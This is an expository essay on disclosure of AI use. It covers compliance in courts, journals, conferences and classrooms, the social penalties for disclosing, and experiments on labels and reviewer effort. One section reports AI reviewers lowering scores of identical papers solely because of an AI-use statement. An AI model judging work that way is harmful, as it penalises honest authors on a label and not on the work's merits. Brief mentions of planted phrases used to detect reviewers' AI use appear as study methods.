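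Supporters can reply that a log doesn't have to catch everyone to be useful. Much hidden AI use is casual, and people who have a good approved tool have less reason to go elsewhere. The records also remain reliable about what they contain. This is a good argument for using logs to reconstruct how a known error happened or to confirm an honest account, but it doesn't justify treating a missing log entry as evidence that someone worked without AI.

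Records also achieve little if nobody reads them. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) showed 447 Microsoft engineers short pieces of code with a label stating whether the author had used AI. The label had no detectable effect on their ratings, but some engineers may have missed it. Written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews of code labelled as AI-assisted and 7 of 236 reviews of code labelled as written without AI, which suggests that some engineers noticed the label. The study didn't ask each participant whether they had seen it, so nobody knows how many did. A log stored in a separate archive is even easier to overlook than a label beside the code.

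A police department could use software to compare each first draft with the signed report and send a supervisor those in which the officer changed nothing. Unchanged reports are a sensible place to look for officers who sign without reading, though the draft may simply have been correct. Random checks also help. If a supervisor compares 2% of reports with the footage, an officer who files ten AI-drafted reports a month has an 18% chance of a check in any one month and a 91% chance over a year. These checks take staff time, and California's law requires agencies to keep the drafts but doesn't require anyone to look at them.

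## Do people disclose when they are told to?

Provenance records can reveal AI use without the signer's help, but a disclosure rule works only if signers obey it. Measuring compliance requires knowing how many people disclosed and how many should have. The first number is easy to count, but the second is usually unknown, so most published figures divide disclosures by all filings or papers, including those written without AI. Sometimes the resulting share is so low that not knowing the second number hardly matters.

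### Canada's Federal Court

Canada's Federal Court has required parties to declare AI-generated content since December 2023. In November 2024 Schmitz reported that the court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French. Chief Justice Crampton later said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 included a declaration, according to National Magazine's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. In May 2025 the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) recorded "only 4–5 at last check". In October 2025 Crampton still said that very few lawyers had made a declaration.

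Nobody knows how many of the 28,000 filings needed a declaration. If only 1% did (280 filings), four declarations would mean a compliance rate of 1.4%. If 10% did, the rate would be 0.14%. According to the CBA minutes, over half the people at a recent immigration law meeting said they used AI. This doesn't show how many of them put AI-written text in a court document, but 1% looks like a low estimate.

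Crampton saw three possible explanations: people were not using AI to draft, they did not know about the rule, or they were deliberately ignoring it. His colleague Alan Diner dismissed the first, saying the court knew AI had been used in more than two of the year's cases. Individual cases provide some evidence about the other two explanations.

In *Hussein v. Canada*, an immigration lawyer filed motions that cited cases the court could not find. The court directed him to provide a book of authorities, a collection of the cases a party relies on. He admitted using Visto.ai, an AI tool for immigration practitioners, only after the fourth direction, according to Gardiner Roberts' *Costs to be awarded in immigration proceeding*. McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and disclose AI use requirements from the Federal Court* reports that he also told the court he had not independently checked the citations.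 Two of the cases did not exist, and a third was real but did not support his argument.

According to Bennett Jones, the judge called generative AI "a perfectly valid tool for counsel". The lawyer would probably have had no trouble if he had disclosed using it and checked his citations. He had to pay $100 personally, which Schmitz reports was the court's first sanction of this kind. Crampton called the order a signal and warned that later ones could be larger, or that lawyers might have to explain why they should not be held in contempt.

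*Hussein* leaves open whether the lawyer knew about the rule when he filed. In another case, the Federal Court dealt with a litigant who certainly knew about the rule, because he had been told about it in an earlier decision. He admitted using generative AI to prepare his submissions and still did not file the declaration.

### Journals

The largest study of disclosure covers scientific journals. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals and more than 5.2 million papers these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, 2 allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy the researchers could find. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

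He and Bu first estimated how much AI-written text the papers' abstracts contained, using a statistical method that works on groups of papers, like the word count described earlier. The share rose steeply from 2023, about equally fast in journals with and without a policy. They take this as a sign that the policies have not worked, but growing AI use doesn't show that a disclosure rule has failed. Nearly all the journals that required disclosure (96.8%) allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect less AI text in them.

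He and Bu examined the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, about 0.1%, disclosed AI use. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. Even in that quarter, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it, which implies that roughly 17% of papers showed such signs.

About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and two thirds of the disclosures appeared in those journals. If journals with and without policies publish similar numbers of papers, that is close to what would happen if the policies had no effect on disclosure.

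He and Bu warn that their detection method can mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI text. It also can't distinguish polishing, which journals typically permit, from having a model write the paper. Some authors who disclosed nothing may therefore have had nothing they needed to disclose. But even if three quarters of the apparent AI use was a false alarm or needed no statement, there would still be only one disclosure for every ten papers that needed one.

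A more serious difficulty is that He and Bu collected the policies in 2025 and did not know when each journal had adopted its own. A paper can take many months to appear, so some authors in the sample must have submitted before any rule applied to them. Others published in journals that never had a rule. The sample also favours open-access papers, whose full texts were easier to obtain.

The count by He and Bu may also have missed some disclosures. It covered statements in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but the second most common place journals asked for a statement was a section just before the references. A few journals collected the information in a cover letter or through the submission system, where readers would never see it. The true disclosure rate could therefore be several times 0.1%.

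Journals that ask every author directly get more disclosures. The BMJ and JAMA groups asked authors at submission whether they had used AI, and a few per cent said yes. That is many times the disclosure rate He and Bu found in published papers, but far below their estimate of the share of papers that contain AI text. The comparison is rough, because the medical journals counted all submissions, including those later rejected, while He and Bu counted published papers from many fields.

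### Conferences

Disclosure is much more common at machine-learning conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi found a statement about AI use in 64% of the 19,525 ICLR 2026 papers they examined and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025. ICLR encouraged authors to put the statement in its own section of the paper, while EMNLP let them disclose in the main text or in a submission checklist.

Some of the authors who said nothing may not have used AI, so neither figure is a compliance rate. Evidence from the next year's conference suggests there were few such authors. ICLR 2027 made the section compulsory, and Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues read the statements in 160 random submissions for *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026). None reported using no AI, so the true share of submissions reporting no AI is unlikely to be above about 2%.

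If AI use was equally common among the ICLR 2026 submissions, more than a third of the authors who used it did not disclose it. The real share was probably lower, because the tools improved a great deal in that year and AI use was probably somewhat less common among these submissions. But it would be surprising if most of the 36% who disclosed nothing had written their papers without any help from AI.

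The 2027 statements also admitted to more. Leysen and colleagues grouped them by the most substantial thing the AI had done:

| Most substantial use reported | Papers, of 160 |
|---|---|
| Help with the text, literature search, formatting or figures | 61 |
| Help with code | 37 |
| Help with the research, such as ideas, analysis or proofs | 37 |
| Research work done largely by the AI, such as running experiments | 24 |
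| AI only as part of the paper's method | 1 |

Of the 160 papers, 98 reported AI use beyond help with the text and similar tasks. In the ICLR 2026 statements, only 16% mentioned code and almost all mentioned editing. Part of the change must come from better tools. Another part may come from the new rule, which lists the tasks that authors have to report. An author who reads "interpreting results" on a list is more likely to remember that she asked a chatbot about a strange graph, and less likely to convince herself that it didn't count. These data can't separate the two explanations.

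A compulsory section can't make authors precise or honest, and some of the statements were vague. "Assist with writing this paper" could mean that a model corrected the grammar or wrote the first draft, and "data generation" doesn't specify which data. Leysen and colleagues rated such statements at the lowest level of AI use they could mean, so the table may understate what the AI did. Authors also tended to write that AI had "helped" with experiments, which is true whether it suggested one setting or ran every experiment. Because every paper in the sample had the section, the study can't show how many authors ignored the requirement.

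### Peer reviewers under a ban

The organisers of ICML 2026 measured compliance more directly, by asking peer reviewers afterwards what they had done. Their rules limited AI use instead of requiring disclosure, but a reviewer who broke them was also hiding AI use from the organisers. Kim and colleagues sent an anonymous survey to reviewers and the area chairs and senior area chairs who oversaw them, and received 1,486 responses.

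Of the 732 reviewers who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) had used a language model anyway. Another 425 had worked under the policy that allowed a model for understanding papers and polishing reviews, and 155 of them (36.5%) admitted at least one forbidden use. The most common forbidden use was brainstorming feedback or questions for the authors (24.2%), followed by drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2%) and identifying the paper's strengths or weaknesses (14.8%).

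Many of the reviewers had chosen their policy, and people who preferred to use AI were more likely to end up where they could, so the higher figure doesn't prove that a looser rule leads to more violations. Still, permission to use AI for one task could easily lead to using it for another. A reviewer who has already given a paper to a model for an explanation of the method can get a list of weaknesses by typing one more question. Of the reviewers who used AI under the limited policy, about two in five went further than it allowed.

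These rates are probably too low. Only about 7% of reviewers responded, and the organisers left out the 1–2% they had already caught breaking the ban. Reviewers who had won the conference's top award made up 41% of the respondents but 25% of all reviewers. Weighting the answers to correct for this changed the two rates only slightly, to 23.3% and 35.9%, but it can't correct for other differences between people who answer surveys and those who don't.

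Results from the detector Pangram also suggest more AI use than reviewers admitted. Kim and colleagues ran it on a sample of reviews and estimated that 52% of those for papers under the ban were fully human-written. The other 48% include reviews that Pangram labelled "mixed", a label it often gives to human reviews with polished language. The ban allowed ordinary grammar checkers, so not all of the 48% were violations. The true rate of violations is probably between the survey figure and the detector's.

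Many reviewers broke the ban, but it did reduce AI use. The organisers randomly assigned a policy to some of the reviewers who had said they would accept either one. Pangram classified 48% of the reviews by those assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% of the reviews by those assigned to limited use. The planted phrases also appeared less often under the ban, in about 1.5% of reviews compared with 2.9% of the others. Of the reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 62% mentioned the policy.

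### What the trial found about decisions

The random assignment also let Kim and colleagues test whether the policy affected review outcomes. Among papers whose authors had agreed to either policy, they randomly assigned 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the limited-use policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the limited-use policy. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 6, and reviewers were about equally confident in both groups.

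The clearest difference was in length. Reviews under the limited-use policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, by 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved that difference, so some of it may reflect a liking for long reviews. (Area chairs gave the ratings, and nobody checked whether the reviews' criticisms were correct.)

This comparison is weak because papers under the limited-use policy could still have some reviewers who were under the ban. A second comparison avoids this problem by using 940 papers that each had reviews from at least one person randomly assigned to the ban and one randomly assigned to limited use. The average scores differed by 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

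This is good evidence that the choice of policy made little difference to scores. It is weaker evidence that AI use makes no difference, because people in both groups used AI. If the ban changed how reviewers worked in only 13% of reviews, the gap that Pangram found, an average effect of 0.07 points across all reviews could come from a shift of about half a point in each changed review (0.07/0.13). If the ban changed 69% of reviews, as the difference in reported AI use between the two policies suggests, the largest shift consistent with the data would be about 0.1 points.

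### Students

The most quoted figure about students comes from King's Business School in London, where students had to declare AI use with their coursework and 74% did not comply. Accounts differ on whether this is 74% of all students or only of those who had used AI.

Suppose that 60 of 100 students used AI. If 74% of the AI users failed to declare it, about 44 students hid their use. If 74% of all students made no declaration, the 74 counted as non-compliant could include all 40 who didn't use AI but forgot the form, leaving as few as 34 who hid their use. Either way, more than half of the AI users in this example didn't declare it, so the study supports the claim that many students ignore such forms. It doesn't prove that three quarters of students conceal AI use.

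### Why people stay silent

These settings differ in too many ways for any comparison between them to isolate one cause, but some explanations fit the pattern better than others.

| Setting | How people learned that they had to disclose or comply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Court, 2024 | A notice to lawyers and parties | 3 or 4 declarations in almost 28,000 filings |
| Journals, 2023 to early 2025 | Author guidelines, where the journal had a policy | Disclosures in 76 of 75,172 papers |
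| EMNLP 2025 | A conference policy, with a checklist as one place to disclose | Statements in 40% of accepted papers |
| ICLR 2026 | A conference policy, with a threat of rejection | Statements in 64% of submissions |
| ICML 2026, under the ban | Reminders on every assigned paper | 22.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted AI use |

Unclear rules explain only part of the problem. At the May 2025 meeting with the Federal Court, almost a year and a half after the first notice, a lawyer was still asking when a declaration was necessary. Under ICML's limited-use policy, 41% of reviewers had used a model to check a paper's technical correctness and 23% had used one to expand their notes into full text, and the policy addressed neither use. Reviewers who thought they might have gone too far often said they hadn't known what was allowed. But the ban was clear, and more than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers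 under it still used AI. Many of the reviewers who admitted inappropriate use blamed their workload, which a clearer rule would not reduce.

Ignorance of the rule probably matters more in courts than at conferences, because many litigants file only once and have no lawyer. Even at ICML, where the policy appeared on every paper a reviewer had to assess, almost 10% of reviewers said in the survey that they weren't sure which policy had applied to them, though some may have forgotten, since they answered about two months after reviewing ended. The Federal Court tried to make its rule better known by posting two videos in November 2024 in which judges explained it with examples. By the following May, it had received perhaps two or three more declarations. Either the videos didn't reach the people who needed them, or ignorance wasn't the main reason people didn't disclose.

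Weak enforcement fits the court's experience well. In *Hussein*, the AI use was discovered because the citations were false. A lawyer who uses AI without disclosing it but checks every case runs almost no risk, and $100 is not much of a deterrent to lawyers who don't check. ICLR's threat to reject papers may help explain its higher disclosure rate, but nobody has tested the threat separately from the conference's other arrangements. ICML also shows that fear of being caught isn't the only reason people obey. Few reviewers can have expected the planted phrases, yet most of those surveyed said they had kept to the ban.

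People may also think that their AI use is nobody else's business. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues, in which the possible reasons for not disclosing included seeing AI use as normal and having decided for oneself that it was appropriate. Such authors aren't necessarily afraid to disclose. They may not mention a chatbot for the same reason that they don't mention a spelling checker, and a promise of fair treatment won't change their minds.

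The design of the form seems to explain much of the nondisclosure. The Federal Court asks for a declaration only from people who used AI, so Crampton could only list possible reasons for the lack of declarations. If everyone who filed had to answer yes or no, hiding AI use would require a false statement, and people who didn't know about the rule would learn of it before they filed. ICLR 2027 partly did this by requiring a statement from everyone, and no author in the sample of 160 claimed to have used no AI.

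The medical journals also asked every author, but only a few per cent said they had used AI, which shows the limits of asking. Their authors may have used less AI than machine-learning researchers, and they were asked earlier, when fewer people used it. But admitting AI use may also feel riskier in medicine. He and Bu suggest that authors worry about stricter scrutiny, bias from peer reviewers and damage to their reputation.

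Lawyers have made very few declarations, even though the Federal Court has promised that judges will not hold a declaration against anyone. They may still have been afraid to declare AI use, because the promise doesn't bind opponents or clients, and they may worry most about clients who pay by the hour.

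## Does disclosure cost those who make it?

If lawyers are right to fear that clients or opponents will hold a declaration against them, a disclosure rule punishes the people who obey it. Suppose a consultant drafts part of a report with AI. If she tells the client, she loses future work worth $500 on average. If she says nothing and the client finds out, she loses $5,000. Silence costs her less, on average, whenever

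chance of being caught × $5,000 < $500,

which means whenever the chance is below 10%. At a 2% chance, silence costs her only $100. To make disclosure the cheaper choice, a rule-maker would have to raise the chance above 10%, raise the loss above $25,000, or get the disclosure penalty below $100.

Some people will disclose anyway because they dislike deceiving others. If 50 of 100 consultants who used AI disclose it, they lose $25,000 between them, while the 50 who stay silent lose about $5,000. Clients will have moved work away from the consultants who disclosed, giving them less reason to do so next time. Careful users have the least reason to disclose because they make fewer of the errors that reveal hidden AI use.

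### Experiments that found a penalty

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people to test whether disclosing AI use reduces trust. Disclosure reduced trust in every one, according to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust also fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had checked the output.

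Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. This favors disclosure only if exposure is likely enough. If exposure reduces trust three times as much as disclosure does, hiding AI use loses less trust on average when the chance of exposure is below one in three.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann describe a later experiment in which 94 people were asked to imagine working in a warehouse and given a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading symbol. The average trust rating was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it. The gap was 0.46 times the typical spread of the ratings (an effect size, or *d*, of 0.46). With so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.9.

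People who knew the director had used ChatGPT also thought his methods less typical and the director himself less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think people notice the unusual method first and then doubt his commitment and authenticity because of it, though the experiment can't establish that order. People also expect a manager to write a dismissal letter personally, so they may be more forgiving of AI use in a spreadsheet.

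*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) covers judgements of competence and motivation rather than trust. In four experiments with 4,439 people, workers expected others to think less of them for using AI, and others did think less of them. An earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), describes three experiments. In one, 1,203 people rated employees who had help from AI, help from another source, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less diligent and less competent than both other groups, so the penalty was not just for needing help. In another, participants had a financial incentive to hire well, and those who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

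Gai, Hou and Tu asked 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company to review identical Python code. They varied whether the supposed author was a man or a woman and whether the author had used AI. Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, reports that the average rating of the author's competence fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale when engineers believed the author had used AI. Their ratings of the code itself did not differ significantly.

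| Ratings compared | Fall in competence rating when the author used AI | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.62 | −0.31 |
| Ratings of men | 0.41 | −0.21 |
| Ratings of women | 0.83 | −0.42 |
| By reviewers who had not adopted AI | 0.90 | −0.46 |
| By reviewers who had adopted AI | No significant change | −0.02 |
| Of women, by men who had not adopted AI | 1.79 | −0.89 |

A *d* of −0.31 is modest. If someone picked one rating at random from each group, the rating for the author who had used AI would be lower about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no penalty.

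Part of the fall may be reasonable, because good code written with AI help is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill than the same code written alone. A reviewer can therefore think less of the engineer even if their opinion of the code is unchanged. But this doesn't explain why women lost twice as much as men. Reviewers credited women with a smaller share of the AI-assisted work (35%, compared with 40% for men), but the gender difference remained after the researchers controlled for that.

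The company installed its own AI coding assistant on every work device and promoted it, yet only 41% of 28,698 engineers used it even once in a year. In a separate survey of 919 engineers, 61% of those who expected almost no penalty from their manager had adopted the tool, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. This doesn't prove that fear kept engineers away, since those who avoid the tool may give fear as a reason afterwards. Fear also can't explain most of the low adoption, because most engineers expected little or no penalty, with an average answer below 2 on a 7-point scale.

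### Reviewers who did not mind

The Microsoft study of code labels partly tested whether Gai's result would hold where nearly everyone uses AI, and it found no effect of an AI label. Of the 447 engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code at least occasionally. Each reviewed the same four pieces of code. Butler and colleagues randomly varied whether a sentence in the description said that AI had helped generate the code or that no AI was used, and whether the author was a junior or a principal engineer.

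The AI label lowered competence ratings by 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06. On the same scale, the penalty at the Chinese company would be about 0.28, well outside that range. But engineers rated supposedly senior authors 0.18 standard deviations higher for competence and their code 0.15 higher, although the code was the same.

The main weakness is that some engineers may have missed the AI label. If only half of the reviews came from engineers who noticed it, the results could be consistent with a true penalty of up to 0.26 among them (0.13/0.5). If that share was below about 46%, the study could not rule out a penalty as large as Gai's. The seniority result doesn't show whether engineers noticed the label, because the author's title appeared with a name and photo at the top of the page, while the AI label was one plain sentence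 in the description. Butler and colleagues also did not register their analysis in advance, and four of the seven researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

Akpinar and colleagues found no penalty for disclosure among machine-learning experts who read research abstracts. As Leysen and colleagues describe the study, the experts rated three versions of an abstract, one written by people, one written by a language model, and one edited by a model. Experts who knew how each version was produced rated all three higher than those who had to guess did, and chose the edited version most often. Uncertainty about AI use may therefore have lowered the ratings of every version, including the one people wrote. If so, not disclosing AI use can also lower ratings, at least among readers who already suspect it.

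The earlier warehouse experiment compared disclosure with silence, and participants who saw only a loading symbol had no particular reason to suspect ChatGPT. A reader who assumes that everybody uses AI won't give the same credit to an author who doesn't mention it. But Akpinar's experts were judging an abstract, not deciding whether to trust or hire its author, so they may not be as tolerant when making those decisions.

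### How AI reviewers react

Authors may also have to worry about how their disclosure will affect AI reviews, because conferences have begun to use AI in peer review. Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and replaced only the statement about AI use. They wrote nine statements, ranging from no AI use to a paper produced entirely by AI. Six AI reviewers then produced 23,652 reviews. Five of the reviewers were language models from Anthropic and Google, and the sixth, Jev, gives a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text.

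These are the changes in the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. The language models gave these ratings without writing a review first:

| AI reviewer | AI polished the writing | AI agent did most of the research | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
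| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

None of the six reviewers showed a statistically significant penalty for AI help with writing, nor did the four tested on help with code and research. The data also rule out a large penalty for such help, since no confidence interval extended more than 0.21 points below zero. All six gave lower average ratings when AI had done everything. When an AI agent planned and ran the experiments and the authors reviewed each step, only the ratings from Jev, Sonnet and Argon fell by a statistically significant amount.

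A fall of 0.1 or 0.2 points can decide whether a conference accepts a paper. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer rated every paper and the organisers accepted the top 27.4%, ICLR 2026's acceptance rate. They then changed the statement on one accepted paper at a time to say that an agent had done most of the research. Some of these papers would have been rejected even without the change, because a second review gave a different rating. Among the reviewers with a significant penalty, the new statement led to the rejection of an additional 8 to 18% of the accepted papers, depending on the reviewer and on whether it wrote a review first.

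In that simulation, disclosing AI use exposes an author whose paper would otherwise be accepted to a roughly 8 to 18% risk of rejection. If the punishment for hiding AI use is also rejection, hiding it is safer whenever the chance of being caught is lower than that. The calculation overstates the incentive at a real conference, where several reviewers and an area chair, most of them people, share the decision. The risk also depends on how the organisers use the ratings. When Leysen and colleagues ranked papers by Jev's probability-weighted average rating instead of its most likely rating, the additional share of rejected papers rose from 13% to 77%. Many accepted papers were then just above the cut-off, so a small fall in rating was enough for them to be rejected.

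The AI reviewers read identical papers and lowered the rating because of the statement alone. Experiments run by an agent may deserve more doubt, but the reviewers had not looked at any code or data that might have justified it. Leysen and colleagues used only one main wording for each level of AI use. Among the statements of AI use, only the one saying that AI did everything did not say the authors took responsibility, so part of its penalty may be due to that omission. The results also do not establish how people would react. Leysen and colleagues knew of no study that tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper.

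### Disclosed AI use in a Texas court

A Texas case shows how an opponent can turn a lawyer's AI use against them. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Lawyers Used AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys* (2026) summarises a report by the news site 404 Media on the prosecution of a man for illegal voting. The case was in the Northern District of Texas, which requires lawyers to disclose generative AI use, and the defence stated in some of its filings that an AI tool had helped prepare parts of them.

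Government lawyers ran several defence filings through the detector Pangram and submitted the results as exhibits. The results were mixed and did not show that AI had written the briefs entirely. The government still told the court that the case had "turned into defense by ChatGPT" and that a human had drafted almost nothing of substance. It also said that it had been trying to limit the effort it spent answering these motions. Chief Justice Crampton had hoped for the opposite in Canada, where disclosure was supposed to make opponents read more carefully.

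Judge Mark Pittman also criticized the arguments, writing that they were "superficially persuasive but fundamentally meritless" and clearly AI-generated. He pointed out that the defendant had three lawyers with decades of practice between them. One of them, Mario Herrera, told 404 Media that he had reviewed and edited the AI-assisted text. He said that the lead lawyer had been in hospital, that he had prepared for the trial in four days, and that the government had not identified any false citations.

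The case doesn't prove that disclosure harmed the defence. The government could have run the same detector on filings that disclosed nothing, and the judge objected to weak arguments as well as to AI. But the disclosure didn't protect the lawyers. Another lawyer in that district who reads about the case could reasonably conclude that the required sentence on the first page gives the other side something to quote.

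### Why students keep quiet

Students describe similar fears. *Examining Student and Teacher Perspectives on Undisclosed Use of Generative AI* (Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 97 college students who used AI for academic work in the summer of 2024. Only nine always disclosed it. Of the other 88, 54% said they feared that people would judge them, 44% feared a penalty, and 37% felt that using AI was cheating.

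Of the 97 students, 52 said their teachers allowed them to use AI in their academic work, so at least 43 of them did not always disclose use that was permitted. Some may have had no duty to disclose it. But students evidently still worry about what others will think, even when they have permission to use AI.

The researchers also interviewed 15 students, who chose carefully whom to tell about their AI use. Several told only close friends, or classmates who were doing the same thing. One feared that others would think her "too reliant or too lazy to do it myself". Another cited ChatGPT in a course where the instructor had approved it, but hid it in courses where the policy was unclear. Students mentioned AI freely in research groups where supervisors used or recommended it. One pasted ChatGPT's code into his own while sharing his screen with his adviser.

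These accounts fit the idea that people hide AI use where they expect a penalty, but some people hide it for other reasons. In the survey, 39% of those who did not always disclose said they wanted an advantage over their peers. One student called using Gemini a trick that his classmates didn't know about. A teacher's promise not to mark anyone down for disclosing would not persuade him to disclose, but a statement that only the teacher could see might.

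### Does the penalty fade as AI use becomes normal?

The two studies of code review suggest that it does. At the Chinese company, the penalty came from engineers who had not adopted AI, and they took off 0.90 points on average. If new users came to think like existing ones, the average penalty would be about 0.02 points in a workplace where only 2.2% of engineers never used AI. That would be too small to detect, and no penalty was detected at Microsoft, where 2.2% never used AI to write code. But people who already thought well of AI were probably the first to adopt it. Others may start using it because their employer expects them to, and still think less of colleagues who use it.

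An experiment by the software company Atlassian suggests that disclosing AI use can hurt workers even where AI use is widespread. In spring 2026, 94% of the American office workers in its survey used AI at work. Atlassian also had 961 workers rate a colleague's email summarising a business proposal. The email was always the same, but a note with it either disclosed AI use or didn't mention AI. Disclosure reduced the share willing to recommend the colleague for a prominent project by 24 percentage points. When the colleague said that AI had supported the team and the client, 51% would recommend them, compared with 43% when the colleague said it had saved time. Both shares were lower than when the note didn't mention AI.

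The penalty for seeming lazy almost disappeared among participants who said their teams celebrated AI use. This suggests that a workplace's attitude to AI matters more than how many people use it. But Atlassian did not randomly assign people to these teams, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to join them. Schilke and Reimann also found in their original experiments that trust fell even among people who often used AI.

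How much the AI did also seems to matter, though the evidence conflicts. Leysen and colleagues cite studies in which readers marked down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, and in which an "AI-generated" label hurt headlines mainly because readers assumed no person was involved. Their own AI reviewers showed the same pattern. But Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust even when AI had only proofread. A plausible explanation is that people who see AI as a shortcut object to any use of it, while those who see it as an ordinary tool object mainly when it replaces the person.

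If so, the penalty for assistance should fade as more people see AI as an ordinary tool, but the penalty for delegation may last. A manager who uses AI every day still learns little about an analyst's judgement from a report that AI wrote, so she may be right to give it less weight as evidence of his ability. This is a prediction from comparisons between different groups, as no study has yet followed the same reviewers over several years.

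If delegating work to AI carried a lasting penalty, people would have a reason to disclose that they used it for polishing but not for analysis, which is what a reviewer most needs to know about. Asking for more detail could make this worse. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that trust fell when a detailed statement explained how AI had contributed to an article, but not when the disclosure was a single line. About two thirds of the readers still said they preferred the detailed version.

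Schilke and Reimann argue that compulsory disclosure needs strong enforcement to be fair to those who comply. Leysen and colleagues suggest an easier measure for conferences that use AI reviewers, requiring a disclosure statement but not showing it to the AI. Organisers could similarly withhold the statement from human reviewers and give it only to an editor who decides which papers need closer checks. This would protect honest authors from a lower score based on the statement alone, but reviewers would have to look for errors without knowing what the AI had done.

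## Do reviewers catch more when they know?

Hiding disclosure statements from reviewers does little harm if the statements wouldn't have helped them find errors. Disclosure rules and much of the case for provenance records rest on the assumption that they do help. Researchers could test this by measuring how reviewers rate the work, how hard they check it, or how many of its errors they find, but any of these can change without the others. A peer reviewer who learns that AI drafted a paper may lower her score without rereading any tables, or spend another twenty minutes on it and still miss a reversed sign in an equation. Only the number of errors found shows directly whether knowing about AI use makes review more reliable, and few experiments have measured it.

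### Effects on ratings

Many experiments with AI labels measure only people's opinions of the work. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) had 75 lawyers and law students evaluate the correctness and language of documents labelled as AI-generated or human-written. Correctness meant the participants' impression, not a count of mistakes they had found. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw an article with an AI label. The label made the article seem less accurate but had few other effects.

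A lower rating doesn't show that a reader checked an article better, because readers can trust every labelled article a little less without learning which ones are false. Leysen and colleagues argue that doubt about AI use should instead lead a reviewer to examine the evidence, code and data.

### Effects on effort

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label has that effect on programmers. They had 32 practitioners from 20 organisations review four short Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one.

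Participants looked at labelled code for longer, but they did not read it more closely. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) on one 25-line passage and made no meaningful difference on very short passages. Eye jumps tend to be shorter when people read line by line than when they skim, and the average jump was almost the same with and without the label (95% interval from about 7% shorter to 11% longer).

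Part of the extra time may have come from the label's design. It highlighted the code and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it, which makes it closer to a provenance record than to a bare "AI used" label. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some checked whether the code did what the prompt specified. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found.

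The experiment suggests that workers' claims to check AI output more thoroughly are better evidence of their intentions than of their behaviour. Many participants said they checked the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed that they spent more time on it without reading it more closely. People often misjudge their own attention. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every programmer looked at the author's picture during a code review, but only 2% reported doing so.

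### The abstract-editing trial

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 297 people with a background in computer science. Each participant edited three abstracts of published papers for an imaginary conference. The researchers gave each group either the human-written originals or versions by GPT-4o, and either revealed or hid the source. Participants earned $15 for taking part and another $15 if peer reviewers accepted a randomly chosen abstract from their three.

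Three peer reviewers from a separate group of 159 compared each edited abstract with the published original, and their majority verdict decided whether the edited abstract was accepted. Nobody told the reviewers whether it had started as human or AI text.

| Starting text | Average edit, source hidden | Average edit, source revealed | Accepted, source hidden | Accepted, source revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
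| Human-written | 310 characters | 248 characters | 73.0% | 73.6% |
| AI-written | 245 characters | 210 characters | 70.6% | 77.3% |

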